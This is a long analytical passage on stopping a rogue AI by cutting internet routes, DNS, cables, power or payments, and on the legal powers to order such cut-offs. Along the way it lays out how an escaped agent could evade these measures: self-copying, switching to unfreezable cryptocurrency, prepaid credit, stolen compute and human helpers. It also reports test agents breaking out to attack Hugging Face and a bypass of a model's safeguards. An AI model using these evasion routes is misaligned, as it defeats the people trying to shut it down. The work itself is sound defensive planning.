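The least realistic assumption is that stopping the backbones would be enough. Vermeer worries that a capable AI could set up new routes through smaller networks. The AI might not need new routes, because many networks already exchange traffic without using a backbone. Two Brazilian providers that connect directly in São Paulo could still exchange traffic, and companies such as Google have their own links to many home internet providers.

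Another approach would be to revoke the certificates that show which addresses the backbone companies' networks may use. Five regional registries run the certificate system, four of them outside the United States. Revoking the certificates would make networks that check routes with a security extension called BGPSec reject the backbone companies' routes, but hardly any networks use BGPSec. Vermeer cites a small 2022 survey of networks interested in routing security, in which only 15 percent had reviewed or tested an early version.

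### Turning off the DNS root servers

When someone opens www.example.org, their computer requests the site's numerical address from a DNS resolver, usually run by their internet provider. A resolver with no saved information first queries a root server, which directs it to the servers for .org. Those direct it to the servers for example.org, which supply the address. Without the root servers, such a resolver could not find the .org servers.

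Each of the 13 named root servers is made up of many machines, with 2,003 in total on 11 August 2026, according to Make Tech Easier. Twelve organisations run them, according to IANA's *Root Name Servers*. Nine are American, including NASA, the University of Maryland and Verisign, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers targeting the root servers the easier way to disrupt the internet, because the United States would have to persuade or compel only a few organisations, all at home or in allied countries.

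These organisations might still refuse. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked ICANN, which coordinates internet names and runs one of the root servers, to revoke Russian domains such as .ru and shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022). ICANN replied that its mission did not include restricting access to parts of the internet, whatever the provocation, according to TechRadar's *ICANN rejects call to remove Russian domains from the Internet*. The Dutch operator, RIPE NCC, turned down a related request to withdraw Russian addresses. An AI that threatened everyone would be a much stronger reason to act than a war between two countries, but the operators would want proof of the threat, and gathering it could take days.

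Even if all twelve agreed, names would stop working only gradually, because resolvers save earlier answers in a cache for a set time (APNIC, *The root of the DNS*, 2025). *Using Long TTLs to Survive DNS Attacks* (Wessels, 2012) simulated such an outage in a 48-hour test. It filled the caches of three common resolver programs, sent them a recording of real requests for .com and .net names, and blocked the root servers after ten minutes. At the time, resolvers could save the records for .com for two days, .org for one day and .museum for only an hour. Two of the programs discarded everything after a day, even records that could be saved for longer.

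Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. They may now keep working for longer, because many resolvers can be set to keep using expired records when they get no reply. These resolvers can also store a copy of the entire root file, which APNIC puts at 2.2 megabytes, and then don't need to query the root servers until that copy expires.

An AI could save the same file, or connect directly to numerical addresses instead of using names. The addresses of 10,000 other copies would take up about 40 kilobytes, at four bytes each. Vermeer describes DNS as a solution to a human problem, and doubts that losing it would stop a clever AI. Losing DNS would cause serious trouble for people, most of whom don't know the numerical address of a single website, so turning off the root servers could harm the defenders more than the AI.

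### Disconnecting exchanges and cables

At an internet exchange point, many networks connect and pass traffic directly to each other. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchanges with at least two connected networks, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting all of them would require almost every country to agree, and thousands of people at hundreds of sites to unplug equipment. He considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful.

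A smaller operation might still do a lot of damage, because a few internet exchanges in cities such as São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. He bases this partly on an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all traffic passed through Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2016. That figure is hard to believe, since a message between two German networks does not need to cross the Atlantic. He may therefore be overestimating the effect of such an operation.

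Traffic would also take other paths. In September 2025, damage to several cables in the Red Sea slowed connections between Asia and Europe, but Microsoft kept its cloud service running by rerouting data. Large technology companies have private cables and links that bypass the public exchanges. Satellite connections would remain too. The US government could order SpaceX to turn off Starlink, but it has no such power over Chinese satellite networks.

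Cutting every undersea cable would leave the networks within each continent connected, so copies of an AI in France could still reach copies in Poland. Vermeer concludes that even disabling every internet exchange in the world would probably only slow global traffic.

### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth releases radiation that knocks electrons loose in the upper atmosphere. Their motion creates an electromagnetic pulse, which produces sudden voltages in wires and circuits below. The first part of the pulse is the most dangerous for electronics, and its field can reach 50,000 volts per metre at ground level. The voltage depends on the length of the wire or other metal part that picks it up:

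voltage = field strength × length

A piece of metal one centimetre long would pick up about 500 volts, enough to destroy some small components. Longer wires pick up more, so a computer plugged into the wall is at greater risk than a phone running on its battery.

To produce a field this strong, the weapon must explode less than about 100 kilometres up. The pulse would then affect more than a million square kilometres, but Vermeer estimates that only about 100,000 of those would receive over three quarters of the maximum strength. At that rate, covering the roughly 8 million square kilometres of the contiguous United States would take about 80 explosions (Vermeer's range is 50 to 100), and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Larger bombs would hardly reduce these numbers, because the field stops getting much stronger above a certain explosive power. The atmosphere would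 also need time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long.

Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy, either. In 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* reports that the pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, well over 1,000 kilometres away. Today's electronics are more delicate in some ways, but many have protection against static electricity that might also help against a pulse.

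Buildings offer protection too. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth, which would lower those 500 volts to 50. Many data centres are fairly similar, while an ordinary house gives less protection. The pulse might therefore damage household electronics and the power grid but leave many of the AI's best computers intact. Those computers would eventually run out of generator fuel if the grid stayed down, but by then people would have gone without electricity for days. Weights stored on portable drives in drawers would probably survive too and could be used again.

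Vermeer sets out further conditions. The United States would need enough suitable weapons and missiles to carry them. The attack would also have to do more harm to the AI than to humanity's ability to fight it, which seems doubtful if people lost their communications and the AI had protected computers or robots. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate. They would see American missiles launch and their own infrastructure fail, which is also how a nuclear first strike might begin. A warning from the US government about a rogue AI might not convince them, especially if they had seen no evidence of it themselves.

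He thinks it extremely unlikely that a worldwide attack would meet all these conditions. If the authorities knew which data centres or region the AI was in, he would rather they cut the power there.

### What participants wanted in RAND's exercises

In the four RAND exercises on a rogue AI, participants had little idea how to start responding. Smith and colleagues, including Vermeer, began the scenario with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

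That week of uncertainty would make a worldwide shutdown harder to arrange. Participants wanted to prepare for conflict over Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but to work with China to lock down networks quickly if an AI had done it. They considered the two responses incompatible. Participants in every exercise wanted a private channel to the Chinese government that the two countries had set up in advance.

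Once participants in all four exercises knew an AI was responsible, they wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down particular robots and infrastructure, but doubted the government could do so on a large scale. They had no detailed list of what to unplug, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors instead. In two exercises, they disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines.

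One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, and asked for a separate, trusted communication system. Officials would also need such a system if they shut down the internet themselves.

The exercises give better evidence of what officials would lack than of which responses would work. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation, and the scenario assumed that the AI had spread everywhere. But the missing list, communications and contacts with China are practical problems that a government could fix before any crisis. Vermeer told Vox that against a malevolent AI spread across the world, "we have only bad options left to us".

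### Whether slowing the internet would help

Slowing global traffic would give defenders more time if the AI has to move large files. The table shows how long different transfers would take at three steady speeds. The fastest is modest for a data centre, the second is similar to home broadband, and the slowest is barely fast enough for video.

| What the AI sends | 10 gigabits per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
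|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes and passwords, 5 MB | Under 0.01 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 20.8 GB | 17 seconds | 28 minutes | 1.9 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1,400 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 130 days |

The delays add up as the AI spreads. If each copy makes one new copy at a time, the total doubles with every round of transfers, and ten rounds would turn one copy into 1,024. For a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, this would take about three hours at the highest speed and 13 days at the middle one, if the AI could find enough computers. The slower speed would give people much more time to trace and disconnect the machines.

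But slowing the network would do little to stop an agent from moving to a computer that already has its open-weight model. The agent would only need to send its notes and passwords, which takes less than a minute even at the slowest speed. Slowing the network would also barely affect copies that exchange short written messages.

Video calls would fail, and software fixes would reach damaged machines more slowly. Internet providers could give priority to hospitals and emergency services only if they had planned for it. A hurried attack on exchanges and cables would also cut off some regions completely while leaving others almost as fast as before, and an AI could use the connections that stayed fast.

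Slowing the internet would therefore help mainly against an AI that must transfer its own large weights and has not yet spread far. Defenders could get much of the same delay by limiting how much data can leave AI data centres. A chatbot's written answers contain very little data compared with a model's weights, so the limit could be fairly strict without affecting most users. It would have to apply to a whole site, or the AI could send a different piece of the file from each server. Data centres that also store videos or backups would need a separate connection for them. This would take preparation, but owners could do it one site at a time, without waiting for worldwide agreement.

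## Cutting off payments

Banks and payment companies sometimes refuse to serve a particular person, organisation or activity, a practice called financial deplatforming. They could do the same to an AI agent on rented servers. How quickly that would stop the agent depends on the system that moves its money (its payment rail) and on how much it has paid for in advance.

### Who can refuse a card payment

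Suppose an agent uses its owner's card to buy $40 of computing time from a cloud company. The company's website sends the card details to a payment processor such as Stripe, which passes the request to the cloud company's bank. That bank sends it over a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and sends its answer back the same way, all within seconds. The cloud company usually receives the money one to three business days later.

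Any of these companies can stop the purchase. The issuing bank can decline one payment or cancel the card, which affects only the cardholder. The processor or the seller's bank can drop the seller, which then can't take cards from anyone until it finds a replacement. Finding one can be quick. WishTender, a wish-list site for online creators, announced in a single message that Stripe had dropped it and that it had a new financial partner, 404 Media reported.

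Changing payment processors doesn't help a seller that the card network itself has barred. Fantia, a Japanese site for content creators, could no longer accept Visa or Mastercard but still took other cards and bank transfers, according to Automaton's *Another Japanese content creators' platform loses Visa/Mastercard support*.

The bank that issued the card is the best place to stop an AI agent's payments, because dropping the cloud company the agent pays would cut off all of that company's other customers. But the bank sees only that a customer's card paid a cloud company, so someone has to tell it which card to cancel unless the agent identifies itself.

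### Bank transfers, stablecoins and bitcoin

In a domestic bank transfer, the sender's bank takes the money from the sender's account and sends it through a national payment system to the recipient's bank. Either bank can refuse the transfer or freeze its customer's account. The operator of the payment system can exclude a whole bank but rarely deals with individual customers. International transfers often pass through one or more intermediary banks, each of which can also hold or reject the payment. SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks, can disconnect a bank but not normally one of its customers.

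A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. Its owner has a secret key that controls an address on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. The owner pays by signing a transfer with the key, and computers called validators add the transfer to the ledger without needing a bank's approval.

Tether and Circle, which issue the two main stablecoins (USDT and USDC), can stop any address from sending their tokens by adding it to a blacklist in the token's software. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* notes that Tether often freezes tokens at the request of police before formal legal proceedings begin, and sometimes does so based on its own analysis. Tether (2026) announced in April that it had frozen more than $4.4 billion in total, including $344 million at two addresses.

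Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them. A bitcoin miner or Ethereum validator can leave a payment out of the ledger, but another may include it. The exchanges where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money can refuse a customer or freeze a deposit. An agent that earns bitcoin would not need an exchange unless it wanted to pay a company that accepts only dollars.

### How much issuers froze after the Binance theft

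The theft from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026 provides the best measurements of how fast issuers can act. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), using figures from the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, reports that the thieves took most of the $6.36 billion in about 20 minutes. Tether froze 971 million tokens 37 minutes after the main transfer. Three minutes later, Circle froze 823 million. Within four and a half hours of the start of the theft, issuers and a few other companies had frozen about $2.7 billion, or 42 percent of the stolen funds.

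Another $2.4 billion was in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze. The thieves also traded about $325 million in stablecoins for $285 million of ether, accepting a loss of more than 10 percent to avoid a freeze. When thieves robbed another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, almost everything they took was ether, and some weeks later companies had frozen only about 3 percent of it.

*How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the freezes reduced the estimated loss to between $3 billion and $4 billion. They worked so well partly because the theft was enormous and Binance noticed it at once. Nobody would raise the same alarm about an agent that received $1,000 a day for apparently legitimate work, and the agent could convert each payment into ether soon after receiving it.

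### WikiLeaks from 2010

WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents and relies on donations, began releasing US diplomatic cables in late November 2010. Within about ten days, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Western Union and Bank of America stopped handling its donations. No court had ordered them to. WikiLeaks received $135,000 in the 24 hours before the card companies acted, according to Reuters' *WikiLeaks says blockade threatens its existence* (2011).

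Donations to WikiLeaks fell from an average of more than 100,000 euros a month in 2010 to between 6,000 and 7,000 in 2011. Its founder, Julian Assange, blamed payment companies' refusal to process donations for the loss of 95 percent of its revenue. The refusals probably caused somewhat less of the loss than he claimed, because 2010 had brought WikiLeaks exceptional publicity and some donors would have lost interest anyway. But a handful of companies clearly cut off most of its income in a few days.

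The cutoff took much longer to affect WikiLeaks's work. The foundation that collected its donations had received nearly $900,000 through PayPal and $960,000 by bank transfer in 2010, and reported spending only $555,000 on WikiLeaks, according to Transcend Media Service's *Without Credit Card Donations, WikiLeaks Facing Funding Crisis*. Silicon UK reported that WikiLeaks lived on its reserves for eleven months before it suspended publishing in October 2011 to raise money.

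WikiLeaks began accepting bitcoin donations in June 2011. In July a replacement processor began handling card donations, but the card companies soon blocked it. WikiLeaks was publishing again by December. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local card company to resume processing the donations.

An agent with savings could also keep working long after its income stopped. It might even replace a blocked payment method more easily than WikiLeaks, which depended on thousands of donors, many of whom would give up if they had to learn to use bitcoin. An agent with a few paying customers would only have to persuade those few to switch.

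### Protesters' accounts in Canada, 2022

In February 2022 truckers and other protesters occupied central Ottawa for about three weeks. GoFundMe, a fundraising website, cancelled a campaign that had raised about C$10 million for them. Organisers moved to a rival site, GiveSendGo, and an Ontario court froze the money they raised there. Supporters also gave roughly C$1 million in bitcoin, and organisers passed much of it to truckers by handing out envelopes containing the keys needed to spend it.

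On 15 February the federal government ordered banks to stop serving people taking part in the blockades. Public Safety Canada's *Follow-up from SECU appearance of February 25, 2022* (2022) explains that the police supplied the identities and the banks then decided which accounts to freeze. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2022) reports that the police made 57 disclosures, covering 18 individuals and 39 vehicles, and that banks froze at least 257 accounts, including credit cards. The police also passed on 170 bitcoin addresses.

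The finance department estimated that up to C$7.8 million was frozen in as many as 210 accounts, Wakerell-Cruz reports in *Convoy supporters' bank accounts still frozen*. An official told lawmakers that banks had started to unfreeze accounts by 22 February. Police had cleared the city centre over the preceding weekend, so it is hard to tell how much the freezes helped end the protest.

This case shows that banks can freeze hundreds of accounts within a week, starting from a short list of names. It worked because the protesters were there in person, their vehicles had number plates, and their accounts were in their own names. The police would have no comparable list for a rogue agent that used stolen identities. Freezing the agent's accounts would be much easier if it had one known owner, because a bank could find that person's other accounts too.

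### Russian banks and SWIFT

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union ordered SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, to disconnect seven Russian banks. The EU published the ban on 2 March and it took effect on 12 March, so the banks and their customers had ten days to make other arrangements. The EU left Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, connected until June and Gazprombank for longer, partly because Europe was still paying for Russian energy.

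VTB, the largest of the seven, lost about 613 billion roubles in 2022. Much of the loss came from other sanctions, which froze its assets abroad. It was profitable again in 2023. Companies that needed to send or receive money across borders used banks that were still connected, the Chinese currency or intermediaries in other countries.

Payments inside Russia mostly kept working. After sanctions in 2014, the central bank had set up its own messaging system for banks and a domestic system for processing cards. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad but still worked at home.

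Disconnecting a bank from SWIFT affects all of its foreign business at once, so it would be a poor way to stop one AI agent among the bank's millions of customers. It would also have little effect on an AI service that buys its computing domestically, since a Russian company, for example, could still pay a Russian data centre in roubles.

### Tornado Cash, 2022 to 2025

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. It consists of smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using it, citing its use by North Korean hackers.

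Companies reacted quickly. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC in the mixer's contracts, GitHub took down the code, and the main website went offline. Deposits fell sharply. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that the contracts still worked for anyone who could reach them another way, because not even their original developers could change, delete or restrict them. A court ruled against the Treasury in November 2024, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025.

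Many validators also built Ethereum's ledger in a way that left out Tornado Cash payments. Each new page of the ledger, called a block, takes 12 seconds, and at the peak in November 2022 about 79 percent of blocks came through services that excluded such payments. That left 21 percent that might accept one:

average wait = time per block ÷ share of blocks that accept the payment = 12 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 57 seconds

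If 99 percent of blocks had excluded the payments, the average wait would still have been only 20 minutes. To stop the payments permanently, a large majority of validators would also have had to reject other validators' blocks that contained them, which never happened. Persuading most of a blockchain's validators to leave an agent's payments out of their own blocks would therefore delay those payments very little.

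### Civitai, 2025

The payment cutoff closest to AI involved Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models and pay to use them on its servers. Its users had made sexual images of real people without their consent, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. In May 2025 Civitai's card payment processor decided to stop serving it.

Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they would be unable to buy Buzz, the credit they spent on images, or start or renew a membership. It urged them to buy a year's membership before the deadline, which would bring in some cash in advance. The processor left a day early, on 22 May. Civitai promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and to restore card payments the following month.

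By October Civitai was offering card payments on a separate site, Civitai Green, which did not allow sexual content, while the original site still did. Civitai does not seem to have published how much revenue it lost. A competitor, Tensor.Art, also restricted sexual content and images of real celebrities under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

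So payment companies can change what an AI business offers, sometimes within days. They could do nothing about models that people had already downloaded.

### What AI needs to buy

A person running a local model pays only for electricity once they have the computer. A gaming computer that draws 350 watts for four hours a day uses 42 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $8 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. This charge is part of the household's electricity bill, so a bank can't refuse it separately. If the bank froze the owner's account, the electricity company would usually send reminders for weeks before it cut off the home.

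An agent on rented servers mainly has to buy computing. It may also need subscriptions, telephone numbers to open accounts, website addresses, and access to data or to a better model. Some tasks, such as collecting a parcel or signing a lease, require a person, who will usually expect wages. An agent that steals money or sells services also needs a way to receive payments, which gives banks another place to block it.

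### How agents pay in 2026

The simplest way for an agent to pay is through a connected account. A user gives the agent access to a shop account with a saved card, or gives it a card with a spending limit, and it buys things in the user's name. These are ordinary card payments, and the user can cancel the agent's access or the card.

Several companies have also created standards for agent payments. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, describes four of them:

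| Standard | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google | Lets a seller verify that the user authorised the agent's purchase |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | Lets a user buy from a shop inside a conversation with an AI assistant |
| MPP | Stripe and Tempo | Lets software pay for services such as data or the use of a model |
| x402 | Coinbase | Makes a stablecoin payment part of a request to a website |

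Cards are poorly suited to the smallest purchases. Stripe's standard American rate is 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), so the fee on a 10-cent purchase would be about three times the price. Grigera Naón reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026) that more than 87 percent of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that handles most of them, were for less than 10 cents.

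With x402, an agent can buy something from a website, such as a weather forecast, without a person's approval. The agent requests the forecast, and the website replies with a price. The agent then repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and sends it to the blockchain, usually paying the small network fee itself, and the website delivers the forecast.

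There are many x402 payments, but the amounts are small. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count. The three studies cover different periods and identify x402 payments slightly differently, so their totals can't be added together.

| Study | Blockchains and period | Payments | Total value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 280 days to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
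| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days in mid-2026 | 11.6 million | $639,000 | 5 cents |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

Most of these payments were probably not made by agents buying things they needed. Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. About 85 percent of the payments stayed within a group of linked wallets, and some wallets paid themselves. Because facilitators cover the fees, anyone can inflate the count almost for free. Only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service listed in the main x402 catalogue, although as much as $20 million might have been genuine.

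Hodge instead removed suspicious payments, which left $25.6 million, and then looked for behaviour that an ordinary automated script would be unlikely to show. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the remaining money, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, passed his two tests. He acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that buy the same thing repeatedly. Both studies suggest that agents' independent spending on x402 is still tiny.

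### Where agent payments could be stopped

x402 is very centralized. USDC accounted for 99.6 percent of the value in Hodge's count, so Circle, which issues USDC, could freeze nearly any wallet that uses x402. A single facilitator relayed 63.5 percent of the payments on Base. A facilitator can't take an agent's money, but it can refuse to relay the agent's payments. The agent would then have to find another facilitator or a seller that accepts direct transfers.

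A freeze would have to be fast to stop the money from being spent. Grigera Naón reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the median new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit. Tether and Circle needed about twice as long to freeze funds in the Binance theft, even with everyone involved looking for the money. But around 90 percent of the active wallets in one sample received another deposit within 30 days, mostly from developers topping up their agents' allowances. An agent that earned nothing itself would gradually run out of money if those deposits were stopped.

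Agents will probably have more ways to pay soon. Dune reports that Visa has developed a card version of MPP and that the company Lightspark has extended it to Lightning, a system for fast, small bitcoin payments. If these become common, an agent whose USDC wallet Circle had frozen could pay through a system Circle doesn't control, provided it had money elsewhere.

### Prepaid credit, stolen computing and helpers

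An agent can also keep running without making any payments of its own if it uses prepaid credit, which many cloud and AI companies sell. Freezing the buyer's bank account after the purchase doesn't affect the credit, because the bank has already sent the money. Only the company that sold the credit can cancel it.

Companies that bill at the end of the month also give their customers time. If an agent's card stopped working the day after it had paid a bill, the provider might not notice until the next bill, and might then allow a week or two for payment. Providers usually set low spending limits for new customers to limit their losses, so this delay would help an agent with an established account more than one with a new account.

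An agent that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it. Criminals have long used infected computers and stolen cloud passwords to mine cryptocurrency, leaving the owners with the bill. An agent could use the same methods to run itself, and banks would see only a company paying its usual cloud provider. The best defence is for the owner to notice the extra use. A small company would surely notice an additional $30,000 on its bill, but a large one might overlook a few hundred dollars.

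Finally, a person can pay on an agent's behalf. That person might sympathise with the agent, expect a share of its earnings or believe they are working for an ordinary employer. Banks already look for people who pass on money for criminals, mainly by checking for deposits that leave an account soon after they arrive. A helper who pays a modest cloud bill from their salary wouldn't show this pattern. But helpers can change their minds or talk to the police, and an agent that relies on one person's card loses its funding if that person stops paying.

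### How long a prepaid balance lasts

The most expensive case is an agent that rents a server with eight B300 chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Rental prices vary a lot, so assume $5 an hour for each chip. For a 30-day month, which has 720 hours:

monthly cost = number of chips × price per chip-hour × hours = 8 × $5 × 720 = $28,800

After a freeze, the agent can make no further payments, and its prepaid balance runs down:

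days left = prepaid balance ÷ cost per day

The table compares the Kimi server with two cheaper arrangements. In one, the agent rents a single gaming card to run a 27-billion-parameter model, at an assumed 50 cents an hour. In the other, it buys 5 million tokens a day from a company that hosts an open-weight model, at an assumed average of $3 per million.

| What the agent rents | Cost per day | Cost per month | $1,000 lasts | $10,000 lasts |
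|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight B300 chips for Kimi K3.1 Pro | $960 | $28,800 | 25 hours | 10 days |
| One gaming card for Qwen3.8 27B | $12 | $360 | 83 days | 2.3 years |
| Hosted model, 5 million tokens a day | $15 | $450 | 67 days | 1.8 years |

A freeze could therefore stop an agent running its own large model within days or weeks, unless it had large savings. The Kimi server alone would cost more per month than the $5,000 to $11,000 that Hodge estimates all likely agents on x402 spend together. An agent that could afford the server would almost certainly be using cards, bank transfers, larger cryptocurrency payments or somebody else's money.

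The agent could also switch to a smaller model before its balance ran out. Suppose it had been earning exactly enough for the Kimi server and then lost 95 percent of its income, the share WikiLeaks says it lost itself. The remaining $1,440 a month would pay for four gaming cards running day and night. The agent would be less capable, but it could still run and look for new income.

The cloud company can act much faster than the bank, because it can shut down the server at once, whatever the balance. A declined payment might also alert the agent, which could use its remaining hours or days to copy itself elsewhere. Investigators who find a suspicious payment would often do better to leave the account open briefly, trace the payment to the cloud company and ask it to disconnect the server before the bank freezes the account.

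## Who may order a cut-off, and how quickly

A cloud company can usually disconnect a customer's server without an order, because its terms of service let it suspend accounts that cause harm. Governments need legal powers to order a cut-off when a company refuses, hesitates or fears a lawsuit. Lawmakers wrote most of these powers for wars, riots and foreign enemies, and it is often unclear whether they cover an AI.

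The most serious escape so far ended without any such power. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test found a way to exchange messages, and some broke out onto the internet. *The Law of Stop* reports that about 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, and until then a government would not have known which developer to give an order to.

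### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing American law has to an internet off switch. It lets the President close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. In January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress added a power over "wire communication", which the President can use only after proclaiming a war, or a threat of war, involving the United States.

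Mobile phones and satellite terminals use radio, so an ordinary national emergency might be enough to justify turning them off. Large data centres connect through fibre-optic cables, which probably count as wires and so fall under the stricter condition. Section 706 is therefore easiest to use against radio connections, which matter least to an AI on rented servers.

The reach of section 706 is disputed. The Act's definition of wire communication includes cables and related equipment and services, which seems broad enough to cover an internet provider. In 2010 Senator Joe Lieberman's committee argued that section 706 already let the President shut down a network, and presented its own cybersecurity bill as the narrower option. Sceptics reply that Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs in 1942. It is also doubtful whether a rogue AI with no state behind it is a "threat of war",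 or whether a cloud company's servers are communication facilities. No President has used section 706 to close any part of the internet, so the courts have not settled these questions.

A President could sign a proclamation within an hour, but the carriers would then have to implement it. They have some practice with smaller requests. Since 2006 the government has had a procedure to shut off mobile service in an area where someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. A federal centre checks that each request is genuine and passes it to the phone companies. A similar procedure could cover disconnecting a single data centre.

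### The British power over networks

The United Kingdom has a newer and broader power. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can, on reasonable grounds, direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or service to protect public safety, public health or national security. This requires no war or emergency proclamation. The company can object after the order takes effect.

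An order under section 132 applies to a named company and can be limited to some of its services, so it would probably suit an operation against one data centre better than section 706 would. Taking the whole country offline would require orders to many companies, and no British government has tried it.

### Sanctions and frozen accounts

Most American financial sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The President declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least largely from abroad. The Treasury can then name people and organisations whose property American banks and companies must freeze. The freeze applies as soon as the Treasury publishes the name, without advance warning or a judge's approval. An emergency over foreign cyberattacks has been in force since 2015, so the Treasury would not need a new declaration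 to name a foreign group that used AI for hacking.

The law fits a rogue agent badly. An agent is neither a person nor an organisation, so the Treasury would have to name whoever operates it and list its cryptocurrency addresses under that name. If an American fraudster ran the agent in Virginia, the threat would not come from abroad, and prosecutors would have to ask a judge for a seizure warrant. The Treasury may also be unable to act against the software itself, because an appeals court held in the Tornado Cash case that programs nobody can own or control are not property that it can block.

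Canada's Emergencies Act also covers threats from inside the country. The government first used the 1988 act on 14 February 2022, when it declared an emergency over the truckers' protests. It ordered the account freezes the next day. Banks needed no court order, and the government protected them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. A public inquiry concluded a year later, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal standard for declaring an emergency.

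The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, ruling that the declaration was unreasonable. It also found that the financial measures breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, partly because they set no objective standard for freezing an account. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in January 2026, almost four years after the freezes.

### The June 2026 order against two hosted models

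The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can take a hosted model offline. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for general use. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials it had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at 1 pm on 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models.

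At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a written order from the US government to suspend access to Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 pm. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

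The order barred foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the models would have to go offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told him that was the goal.

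The government has not published the legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably used a letter that immediately requires one company to have an export licence. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. He finds the authority plausible, but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

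Restoring access to the models took much longer than cutting it off. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and general access to Fable returned the next day.

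The order worked because one company ran the service, controlled the weights and obeyed. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, people around the world could have downloaded them before the order arrived, and Anthropic could not have stopped those copies afterwards. American export rules also generally exclude software that is already public. An order to a foreign developer such as Moonshot AI would have been even harder to enforce.

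### How long each route might take

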